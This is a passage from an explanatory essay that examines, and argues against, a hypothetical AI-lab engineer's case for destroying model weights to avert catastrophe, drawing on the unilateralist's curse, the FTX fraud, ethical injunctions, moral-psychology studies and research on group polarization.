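The ten beliefs are probably not independent, though. A lab with poor tests is also more likely to ignore warnings, and if the beliefs were either all true or all false, the chance that all ten were true would be 90 percent. She could also reply that a 35 percent chance of saving everyone would justify a great deal. Both points are fair, so the calculation doesn't defeat the argument by itself. But it does mean she should think hard about what her act would do if she were wrong, since she may well be more likely to be wrong than right.

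### Premise 2: the act changes the probability

Premise 2 leaves out the direction of the change. Suppose the engineer thinks that destroying the weights has a 0.10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Destroying them might also cause such a catastrophe, for example if a more reckless company takes the lead, or if the lab reacts by shutting its safety researchers out of the next project. If the chance of causing one is 0.08 percent, her act saves 1.6 million lives in expectation, but if it is 0.12 percent, her act loses 1.6 million.

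The two estimates differ by four chances in ten thousand, and nobody can predict the effects of an unprecedented act that precisely. Higher stakes don't solve this problem, because they multiply the harm of a mistake along with the benefit of success.

She could answer that doing nothing has unknown effects too, so she has to go with her best guess. She is right that obeying the rule isn't automatically safe, and her answer would be good if she had only two options. But she can also take her evidence to the board or a regulator, or resign and explain why, and other people can then still correct her if she is wrong. When she can barely tell whether an act would help or harm, it makes sense to prefer one she can take back.

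### Fifty people with the same choice

Her best guess is also less trustworthy than it seems to her, because other people could do the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with a simple model. Several people can each take some action alone. All of them want only the common good, and each judges independently whether the action would help. Suppose that it would in fact do harm, and that each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. The probability that all *n* people judge correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of them gets it wrong and acts is

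1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 50 employees can each destroy the weights, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that they should, the probability that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If the same 50 people decided by majority vote, the chance of a mistake would be practically zero.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar winner's curse in auctions, where the winner valued the item more highly than anyone else did and so may have paid too much. One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas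 of farmland.

The 64 percent figure depends on people making mistakes independently. Colleagues who read the same papers and spend time together will tend to make the same ones. In the extreme case, where all 50 always reach the same verdict, the chance that anyone acts wrongly falls back to 2 percent. But a vote would then offer no protection, because they would all make the same mistake.

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way to do this is for the engineer to ask, like a careful bidder, how good the act would look if she knew that everyone else who could do it was less enthusiastic and had decided against it.

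In one version of their model, the benefits of possible actions vary around zero, and people's errors in estimating them are about as large as that variation. A person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, only if it is more than one standard deviation above. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that whether the curse affects a group depends on how its members reason.

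Most people can't do this calculation for a real decision. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought," meaning that people could defer to the law, an institution or a vote while continuing to disagree.

The obvious objection is that progress has often depended on people who refused to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the hopeless American position in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. The second reply is unconvincing, because outsiders couldn't judge documents they had never seen, and whoever chooses the voters can usually get the result they want.

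*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, notes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something. A manager could misuse it to silence a whistleblower. But the curse applies to managers too. If five labs could each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic lab would decide for everyone whether one is released.

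### Premise 3: expected value decides what is right

Sam Bankman-Fried was unusually frank about accepting premise 3. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away. He took part in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By 2022 he was the largest source of funding committed to the movement's projects, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which had held him up as an example.

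Bankman-Fried was also a utilitarian, who thought the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to society as a whole. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that the answer was yes.

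Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised some caveats, such as that the second Earth would have to be a real addition and that in practice one could hardly know the odds, but he was willing to play the game as described. When Cowen objected that he would play until nothing was left, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

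The table shows what happens to someone who stakes everything on such a bet again and again.

| Number of bets | Rise in expected wealth | Chance of not being ruined | Wealth of a player who wins every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% | 2 times the start |
| 5 | 10% | 3.5% | 32 times |
| 10 | 22% | 0.12% | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 49% | 0.00014% | about a million times |

A 51 percent chance of doubling the stake is worth 1.02 times the stake, so ten bets raise expected wealth by about 22 percent. But the player must win all ten to have any money left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12 percent. The average rises only because the rare winner ends up with 1,024 times the starting amount. Someone who strictly follows expected value should still take the eleventh bet.

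This attitude to risk makes more sense for charity than for private wealth. A second billion dollars won't make a rich man much happier, but it can buy nearly as many malaria nets as the first. And if many donors take separate risks, their gains and losses tend to average out. Even so, a gambler who wants his money to grow as fast as possible over a long series of these bets should stake only 2 percent of it each time, and a bet on humanity's survival can't be limited to a small share like that.

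Expected value reasoning also fails when possible payoffs are infinite, because even the smallest chance of infinite happiness outweighs everything else. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he knew of nobody who had thought about this problem and come away satisfied, but he still considered it relevant.

A person can reject his bet by caring more about avoiding ruin than about raising the average. That won't necessarily stop the engineer, who may see releasing the model as the gamble and sabotage as the cautious choice. A stronger objection to her version of premise 3 is that the total isn't all that matters, because it can also matter whether she has any right to impose a risk on other people. She could fairly answer that her managers are imposing one too, but she doesn't gain the right to gamble with everyone's lives just because they are doing it without that right.

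### Premise 4: the cost of breaking the rule is small

FTX's terms of service stated that the digital assets in a customer's account did not belong to FTX and could not be loaned to it. *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2024) describes how Alameda obtained customers' money anyway. FTX told customers to wire dollars into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent them. Bankman-Fried also had a colleague change FTX's code so that Alameda could run a negative balance and draw on a $65 billion line of credit. FTX automatically sold other customers' positions when their losses exceeded their collateral, but it exempted Alameda. The money went to property in the Bahamas, risky investments, political donations and repayments to Alameda's lenders.

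FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to the sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, and in September he asked the US Supreme Court to review it (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

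Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and would have repaid people in full over time. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) reports the court's reply that he defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. This point about the law of fraud is also a good objection to premise 4. Someone who judges a broken promise only by how things turn out misses part of what is wrong with it. The customers had not agreed to the bet, and it would have wronged them even if he had won.

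Breaking rules can also harm the cause itself, which matters even to a defender of the argument who thinks the stakes outweigh the other harms. The scandal removed a large source of money for the projects Bankman-Fried wanted to support, and 80,000 Hours publicly withdrew its endorsement of him. If the engineer's sabotage leads regulators to dismiss warnings about AI, and this raises the probability of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, which would cancel the whole benefit in her original calculation.

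Breaking one rule may also make it easier to break the next. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud, testified about Bankman-Fried's influence on her. She said that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders (Fortune, 2023).

### Did Bankman-Fried's ethics cause the fraud?

According to InsuranceNewsNet, in *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried did not think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She said his view made her more willing to lie and steal over time.

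Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyers used his ethics in his defence. *Samuel Bankman-Fried's Sentencing Memorandum* (Mukasey Young LLP, 2024) quotes friends who described a man who drove a basic car, wore ragged T-shirts and was never motivated by greed. In court, Marc Mukasey said that his client made decisions not with malice in his heart but "with math in his head". The prosecutor replied that, in that case, Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it (Axios, 2024, *It haunts me every day*).

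In their memorandum, the prosecutors blame greed and hubris, citing the luxury property and Bankman-Fried's belief that he might become president and the world's first trillionaire. But they also say that he ignored his customers' expectations because he believed "he could put their money to better use", which is close to the defence's account of how he thought. Judge Kaplan didn't believe that he had acted out of altruism, and said he had wanted great political influence. Yet Fortune (2024) reports that Kaplan seemed most struck by Ellison's account of Bankman-Fried telling her he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if the other outcome made it at least twice as good.

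Several of these people had something to gain. Ellison was cooperating with the prosecution and hoping for a lighter sentence, and Mukasey was asking for one for his client. The evidence of ambition is also of limited use, because a man who wants to do as much good as possible has a reason to want money and power too, though the luxury property is harder to explain that way.

Poor controls explain how he could commit the fraud better than they explain why he did. He controlled both the exchange and the firm borrowing from it, and prosecutors say he repeatedly pressed on when colleagues raised concerns. He had told Cowen that a company should have someone who makes the final call, so that everyone can see in advance how a dispute will end.

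We don't know whether he would have taken the money without his philosophy. Fortune (2024) reports that his mother wrote to the judge that utilitarianism fitted what he already believed, and gave him a more systematic way to think about it and a community of like-minded people. If she is right, he didn't invent his ethics afterwards as an excuse. But many people commit fraud without any moral theory, and most utilitarians don't commit fraud. Most likely, ambition and opportunity would have tempted him anyway, and his ethics removed a reason to resist and made a huge gamble seem respectable.

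### Rules to keep despite a good argument

Someone may find all four premises convincing even though one of them is false. Some people therefore defend rules that we should keep even when we have a seemingly good argument for breaking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls these rules ethical injunctions.

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with an AI system still under construction, whose unfinished goals might lead it to conclude that it ought to do something terrible. Its builders would want it to shut down automatically at that point, instead of using the same faulty goals to reconsider what is right. Yudkowsky thinks people need something similar. If someone concluded that they should murder an innocent person who had helped them, they would be far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

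The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a rule against robbing a bank, even to donate the money. It says such rules protect people from their own cleverness and from "corrupted hardware". The second phrase refers to a theory that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would use power well, because the belief helps them get power, but to tend to use it for themselves once they have it. If the theory is right, the engineer's sincerity is little evidence that she can trust her own judgment.

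LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* adds that some opportunities to break a rule exist only because people keep it. A man planning a murder will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep quiet. A priest who reports him may prevent one murder, but if priests were known to do this, nobody would confess to them. Similarly, FTX's customers deposited money because they expected the company to leave it alone, and the lab gives the engineer access to the weights because it expects her not to destroy them.

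Rule consequentialists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They judge acts by whether they follow rules that have good consequences. Bostrom and colleagues describe a version in which a moral rule is correct if it belongs to the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected consequences. "Destroy your employer's property whenever you calculate that this will save the world" would be a bad rule for people to accept, because so many of them would calculate wrongly.

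The standard objection is that it makes no sense to keep a rule for the sake of good consequences when breaking it would clearly have better ones. The philosopher Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, partly concedes this by including a rule that people should prevent disasters even if they have to break other rules. This exception is sensible, but the engineer believes she is preventing a disaster, so she could use it to justify breaking the rules. To prevent that, the exception would have to cover only disasters that other people can also recognize.

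Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned against maximization in an essay published two months before FTX collapsed. He argued that someone who tries to get as much as possible of one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are very sure they have chosen the right thing. He thought effective altruists mostly avoided trouble because they were moderate in practice and cared about ordinary decency as well. A committed maximizer can reply that the calculation should include ordinary decency at whatever value it has, but people often leave things out of a calculation because they don't know how to value them or haven't noticed them.

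Moral uncertainty is a more modest defence of ordinary rules. The engineer may think that utilitarianism is probably true, but she can't be certain, and sabotage and theft are wrong under many other moral theories, so it seems reasonable to give those theories some weight. But if she gives only a 10 percent probability to the theory that lives saved are all that matters, and multiplies, the 8,000 lives in her first calculation still count as 800, and the theory with the biggest numbers still determines her choice. Moral uncertainty protects ordinary rules only if there is a limit on how far one theory can outweigh the others, for example if each gets votes in proportion to its probability. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to set such a limit.

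### Hiding refugees

During the Second World War, people in occupied Europe hid Jewish families from the Germans, forged papers for them and lied to the police. They were breaking the law, and in Poland the Germans punished such help with death. They were right to do this, and any defence of firm rules has to allow for it.

A flat rule against lying doesn't work. Kant argued that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, and few philosophers have followed him. Always deferring to the law doesn't work either, because, as Bostrom and colleagues admit, deferring to existing institutions can mean deferring to biased ones.

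The other defences handle this case better. An ethical injunction can allow some lawbreaking. Someone who follows the injunction "Never hand an innocent person over to be killed" will lie to the police. Rule consequentialists can say that the world goes better if people accept a rule that permits lying to murderers. Karnofsky's warning hardly applies, because a person who takes in a frightened family is not trying to maximize anything. Nearly every moral theory approves of the rescue, so it matters little how much weight each theory gets.

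The rescuer's argument is also much shorter than the engineer's. He has to believe that the family is in danger, that the police are looking for them and that hiding them will help. If he is 95 percent sure of each belief, and the three are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 86 percent. If he is wrong about the danger, the family will have spent some uncomfortable weeks in an attic. The family asked for his help, and most of the risk falls on him and his household. He has no honest court or regulator to turn to.

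Some of these differences could disappear. Suppose the lab has concealed tests that show the model is dangerous, and the regulator won't listen. The engineer would then have a much better case for breaking her contract, but she could do it by giving the test results to a newspaper, as Ellsberg did with his documents. Other people could then check whether she was right. Destroying the weights wouldn't let them check, and publishing the weights could give anyone access to a dangerous system.

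The case is hardest when the release is tomorrow and no one has time to check whether the engineer is right. If she is, a firm rule against sabotage could lead to a great many deaths. People who defend such rules have to accept this. They can reply only that a mistaken engineer would feel just as certain and just as short of time, and that there are probably many more mistaken engineers than correct ones.

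## Whether abstract moral reasoning changes what people do

The engineer's argument for destroying the weights is less worrying if such arguments rarely change what people do. People often blame abstract thinking when someone commits a terrible act for a principle, but "abstract" can mean different things. It can mean reasoning from general principles, such as the rule that one should save the most lives. It can mean thinking about people who are far away, not yet born, or only a number in a calculation. It can also mean following a long argument to a conclusion that seems intuitively wrong.

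The engineer has all of these habits at once, but psychologists have mostly studied them separately, and nearly always with questionnaires or with choices that don't involve breaking a serious rule.

### Reasoning from principles

Most experiments on principled reasoning use sacrificial dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists usually call the judgment that one should push "utilitarian".

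That label is misleading, because a utilitarian also thinks that everyone's well-being counts equally, including that of strangers on the other side of the world. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people who would push also have this impartial concern, in four online studies of 190 to 283 Americans each.

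In the first study, people who endorsed the sacrifice scored higher on primary psychopathy, a scale of callousness and selfishness (a correlation of 0.29). They were also more forgiving of business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expense account by about $3,000 a year (0.25). The third and fourth studies tested whether people who endorsed the sacrifice also held more impartial views, such as that people in rich countries ought to help the poor abroad, or that it is better to save several children in a distant country than one at home. The correlations were practically zero (−0.03 and −0.04).

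The pattern has exceptions. The link with psychopathy disappeared in the third study. In the fourth, people who thought one should put the greater good above one's own family or country were slightly more willing to sacrifice someone (0.16). But in general, a person may say "push" because he cares about the five or because he doesn't care much about the one, so a lab that screened job applicants with trolley problems would learn little about which of them reason like the engineer.

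Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, go further and doubt that these answers show how anyone reasons. If half the participants in an experiment choose the sacrifice, that half may be utilitarians, or all the participants may be answering at random.

The answers also only weakly predict what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had students answer ten dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a cage with one mouse and a cage with five, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually got a shock.

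Of these students, 84 percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of another 83 students who only imagined the situation. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice but had no detectable relation to the real one. Psychopathy and empathy didn't predict the real choice either. But students who had favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their real choice.

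Critics pointed out that a clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other don't prove that the groups differ. Bostyn and Roets accept in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019) that their study was too small to settle this. The students were also, on average, 55 percent sure that no shock would come, so the choice wasn't entirely real for many of them.

Later experiments found a somewhat stronger link. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 people decided whether to let two people get a painful electric shock or give it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted the choice, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread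 the pain fairly. One did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim, and said fate had decided who was sitting where. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), people's answers to trolley problems helped predict how they made decisions about other participants' money four or five years later.

So principles probably have a small influence on conduct. People also seem to be poor judges of what they would do. The students were more willing to shock a real mouse than an imaginary one, and FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues found in *What we say and what we do* (2012) that people were more willing to hurt others for money in a real situation than a hypothetical one. An engineer who is certain she would never act on her argument could therefore be wrong.

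All of this is far from sabotage, however. In the shock experiments, a researcher offered both options and was present, so participants broke no rule whichever they chose. To commit sabotage, the engineer would have to deceive her colleagues and risk prison.

### Distant and statistical people

The engineer's argument is about billions of people she will never meet. If distance weakens people's ordinary moral reactions, it might make her more willing to break rules for the sake of those strangers.

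The best-known experiments on this suggest the opposite. *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (Eyal, Liberman and Trope, 2008) reports four studies in which people judged wrong acts more harshly, and good acts more favourably, when the acts were distant. In one, participants imagined an offensive act, such as a family eating its dead dog, happening either tomorrow or in a year. The paper's explanation is that people give more weight to principles when an act is distant and to circumstances when it is near. If so, thinking about her plan from a distance should make the engineer judge the sabotage more severely, although it might also make saving humanity look more heroic.

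Gong and Medin came to the opposite conclusion in 2012. They asked 34 American students to think either about why they would look after their health, which encourages abstract thinking, or about how they would do it, which encourages concrete thinking. The students then judged four offences, including cheating in an exam. The "why" group gave an average rating of about 2.5 and the "how" group about 3.7, on a scale where 5 meant "extremely unacceptable". In another experiment, abstract thinking also made students admire good deeds less.

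In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to resolve the conflict with four experiments large enough to detect the effects reliably. How distant an act was in time made no consistent difference. The results supported Eyal and her colleagues on social distance, and Gong and Medin on abstract and concrete thinking. In their reply, *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2014) suggest that people who have been asking "why" start to look for excuses for the offender. They also acknowledge that the effects of time are inconsistent.

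The effect changes direction depending on the method, so it is a poor basis for any claim about radicalization. These experiments also varied how distant the wrongdoing was. The engineer's wrongdoing would be close to her, because it would harm her own employer and colleagues, while the people she hopes to save are far away.

The studies by Kahane and colleagues come closer to her situation because they measured concern for distant people directly. In the second study, participants who identified more with humanity as a whole said they would give more of an imaginary $100 bonus to charity (0.27) and scored much lower on psychopathy (−0.40). They were also slightly less likely to say they would carry out the sacrifice in a dilemma (−0.13). In the third study, people with more impartial views judged torture more wrong (0.23). Caring about distant strangers seems to go with more reluctance to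 hurt people, at least in the general population.

Impartial views don't necessarily lead to action, though. In the fourth study, the researchers gave people a real bonus of up to a dollar and let them donate any part of it to a charity that saves lives in poor countries. Those with more impartial views didn't give detectably more.

*Up Close & Personal*, a paper on how the wording of dilemmas affects people's answers, still gives a reason to worry about numbers. It raises the possibility that a description with few details makes a sacrifice easier to accept because it arouses less emotion, and "a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction" has almost no details. None of the experiments on distance asked anyone to weigh a broken rule against thousands of statistical lives, so they can't show how people respond when the stakes are that large.

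### Following an argument against intuition

Moral philosophers spend their careers studying arguments with uncomfortable conclusions, such as that people in rich countries should give away most of their income. If such arguments strongly influenced behavior, we would expect ethicists to live differently from other professors.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked them about eight issues, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and giving to charity. For some of these, they could compare the answers with behaviour they had observed directly.

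Ethicists had somewhat stricter moral views. But they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue, according to an earlier summary of the study by Schwitzgebel (2011), *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. Of the three groups, they were the most likely to act on their opinions about voting and the least likely to act on their opinions about charity. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey among 417 German-speaking professors, with much the same overall result.

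In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013), Rust and Schwitzgebel treat these findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The findings do challenge that idea, but the comparison is imperfect because people choose to become ethicists, and those who do may have differed from other professors to begin with. Ethicists also defend opposing theories, so if some of them did act on their arguments, their actions might cancel out in the average.

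An experiment avoids the problem that people who choose to study ethics may already differ from those who don't. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), Schwitzgebel reviewed the research and found only four usable studies of what students did, two on honesty and two on donations. They showed no overall effect, and he thought there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

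Schwitzgebel then ran a much larger test with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a short video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked, without the students' knowledge, at anonymized records of what the students bought with their campus meal cards.

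Meat's share of purchases fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat ethics and stayed the same in the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound during the two months of data. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers with 730 students, again found that students bought less meat. All of these students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with factory farm footage.

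These are the best experiments in this literature because they measured what people did rather than what they said. They show that an ethics class can change behaviour, but not that the argument caused the change, since the classes also included discussion among classmates and, for many students, pictures of suffering animals. The change was easy to make, because a student can choose a meatless meal without breaking a rule or losing a friend, and some classmates will approve.

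Together, the studies of professors and students count against the idea that reasoning alone radicalizes people. If a persuasive argument were enough, many philosophers would have given away their salaries. Most people who encounter an argument for doing something drastic admire it or look for its flaw, and then behave as they did before.

### The few who act on every conclusion

Someone could object that looking at averages misses the main risk, which is that a few people act on every conclusion they reach. Such people might act on the engineer's argument even if most would not, and a survey of professors would probably miss them. If one ethicist in a thousand were like this, a sample of 198 would have an 82 percent chance of including none, and even one would hardly affect the average.

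In the meat experiment, the fall from 52 to 45 percent means that students bought about one-seventh less meat, but this average doesn't show how many students changed what they bought. Every student may have cut down a little, or one in seven may have given up meat completely. The second possibility would fit the reply much better.

Very little research deals with such people directly. Perhaps the closest is on people who gave a kidney to a stranger, which is about as far as anyone goes in acting on impartial concern. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper by Kahane and other researchers, describes studies in which these donors recognized fear in faces better than other people did, showed more empathy, and cared more about the welfare of distant strangers. So they seem nearly the opposite of psychopaths, and strong feelings may have moved them more than a chain of reasoning did. But donating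 a kidney is legal and widely admired, so we can't learn much from them about someone who concludes that she ought to commit a crime.

The most relevant recent study on political violence is *By any means necessary* (Snook, Bouhelal and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 209 Democrats, 114 Republicans and 340 police cadets in Kazakhstan, and found that obsessive passion was more strongly linked to violent intentions among people who reasoned in a more utilitarian way. In an experiment with another 280 Democrats, putting people into an obsessive frame of mind increased their violent intentions more if they were more utilitarian. How much people reasoned from duties and prohibitions made no difference to the link in any of the four samples.

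This fits the idea that reasoning matters mainly for people who already have a strong motive. An obsessed person who thinks the end can justify the means has one fewer reason to hold back. However, Snook and colleagues measured how utilitarian people were but did not change it, so their experiment can't show that learning to reason this way makes anyone more violent. If their measure mainly captured willingness to sacrifice people, it may partly reflect the callousness that Kahane and colleagues found. Like most research on this subject, the experiment also concerns intentions rather than acts.

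Little other research from 2025 or 2026 connects utilitarian or abstract thinking with support for political violence. The 2026 experiments by Bélanger and colleagues on heroes and villains deal with how obsessive people see themselves. *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* (2026), which covers 58 countries, mainly distinguishes wanting to attack other groups from wanting to defend one's own.

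A better study would start with people who have already changed their lives because of an argument, such as by giving away half their income or leaving a career. Researchers could follow them for years and record which conclusions they act on and which they reject. Volunteers might not be hard to find, since some members of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, practise acting on whatever their beliefs imply. The most useful question to answer would be whether people who stop eating meat or give away money because of an argument are also more likely to break a promise because of one. The two may have little in common, since giving away your own money takes nothing from anyone else.

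## How isolated groups move toward extremes

So far the engineer has worked through her argument alone. In practice she would probably talk about it, mostly with colleagues who share her worry, and those conversations could change what she believes and what she is willing to do.

### Why like-minded people move further

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people who discuss an issue together to move further in the direction they already leaned. People inclined to take a risk tend to become bolder after a discussion, and people inclined to caution tend to become more cautious. In experiments with mock juries, jurors who favoured low damages tended to agree on even lower ones, and jurors who favoured a stiff penalty tended to agree on a stiffer one.

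One explanation is that the members hear a one-sided set of arguments. Suppose six engineers all suspect that a model is dangerous. Each knows three reasons to think so that the others don't, and all six know the same single reason to think it is safe. After they talk, each knows eighteen reasons to think the model is dangerous and still only one to think it is safe. They may all have weighed these reasons sensibly, but the people who knew other reasons to think it is safe weren't part of the discussion.

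The other explanation is that people want to be good members of their group, and preferably a little better than average. An engineer who thought she was unusually concerned about safety may discover that her five colleagues are just as concerned. To stay ahead she has to go further, and if several of them do this, the group's average position moves without anyone hearing a new argument. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations and a larger effect for arguments.

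How much an outsider can help depends on why the group is moving toward an extreme. She can correct a one-sided discussion by supplying the missing arguments, but she will do less good in a group where members who agree with her lose the others' respect.

### The Colorado experiment

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. They came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers screened participants to make sure the groups were like-minded. In Colorado Springs, for example, they excused people who disliked Dick Cheney, then the Republican vice president.

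Ten groups of about six people took part in the experiment, and the members of each group came from the same city. Everyone first rated three proposals anonymously on a ten-point scale: an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed the proposals and tried to agree on a verdict for each one. Afterwards, the members rated the proposals again, still anonymously.

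The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The largest shift was in Colorado Springs, where people went from roughly neutral about the climate treaty to clearly against it, a change of about two points. The other shifts were smaller, partly because people in Boulder already supported the treaty and civil unions so strongly that they had little room to move. Views within each group also became more similar.

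People in the two cities moved in opposite directions, so being asked the same question twice can't explain the result. Because the final ratings were anonymous, people were not just saying what the group wanted to hear. But members of a group influence one another, so the sample is closer to ten groups than to 63 independent people. The study also measured opinions about public policy, among strangers who met once.

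Sunstein (2009) goes much further, concluding from such research that terrorists are "made, not born" and that like-minded groups can move otherwise ordinary people to violence. The Colorado experiment shows only that discussion can shift opinions, and few people with extreme opinions act on them.

### When discussion moderates people

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades organizing discussions that are nearly the opposite of the Colorado ones. He invites a random sample of the public, mixes people with different views in each group, gives them briefing papers that present both sides, and provides moderators as well as experts they can question. The groups don't have to reach a verdict. In 2019 he and his colleagues brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most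 sharply.

Discussion can also moderate a group that contains two opposed camps of similar size, as long as the members are not too committed. Discussion usually helps, too, when a question has an answer that people recognize once somebody points it out. Engineers who disagree about whether a program crashes can run it, but they have no equally simple test of whether a future model will turn against its makers. The outcome of that discussion therefore depends much more on who takes part.

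These remedies probably work less well on moral convictions, since the students with the strongest convictions about torture best resisted a majority. Whether the disagreement is real also seems to matter, because a person the chair has told to argue the other side is easier to ignore than one who believes it.

### What isolation adds

The people in the Colorado experiment went home to families and friends who had not taken part, whereas members of an isolated group keep talking mainly to each other. Sunstein points out that such a group can discredit whatever outsiders say, so that nothing interrupts the polarization. Members can become isolated even if nobody forbids outside friendships. A member who works late and spends her weekends with colleagues may find her old friends tiring, because she has to explain so much to them, and so lose the people most likely to tell her that an idea is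 crazy.

Her dependence on the group makes objecting harder. In a high-demand group, one that takes up most of its members' time, relationships and loyalty and is hard to leave, the same people may provide her job, her housing and her sense of purpose. She loses little if she quits after a month, but after ten years she may lose her income, her home and nearly everyone she knows, and she has to admit that she spent those years on a mistake. That gives her a strong reason not to look closely at the evidence.

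If secrecy inside a group keeps members from discussing their work with other teams, five people can each have the same doubt and each believe she is the only one. A leader can also tell every team that the others have already agreed.

Finally, the moderates may leave. Suppose a group has ten members, one at each point on a scale from 1 (mild) to 10 (extreme), so their average is 5.5. If the three mildest members quit, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. The other seven have also lost the people who would have argued for a milder view, so further discussion is likely to push them higher. Yudkowsky called this the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs, because a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

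### Political groups that went underground

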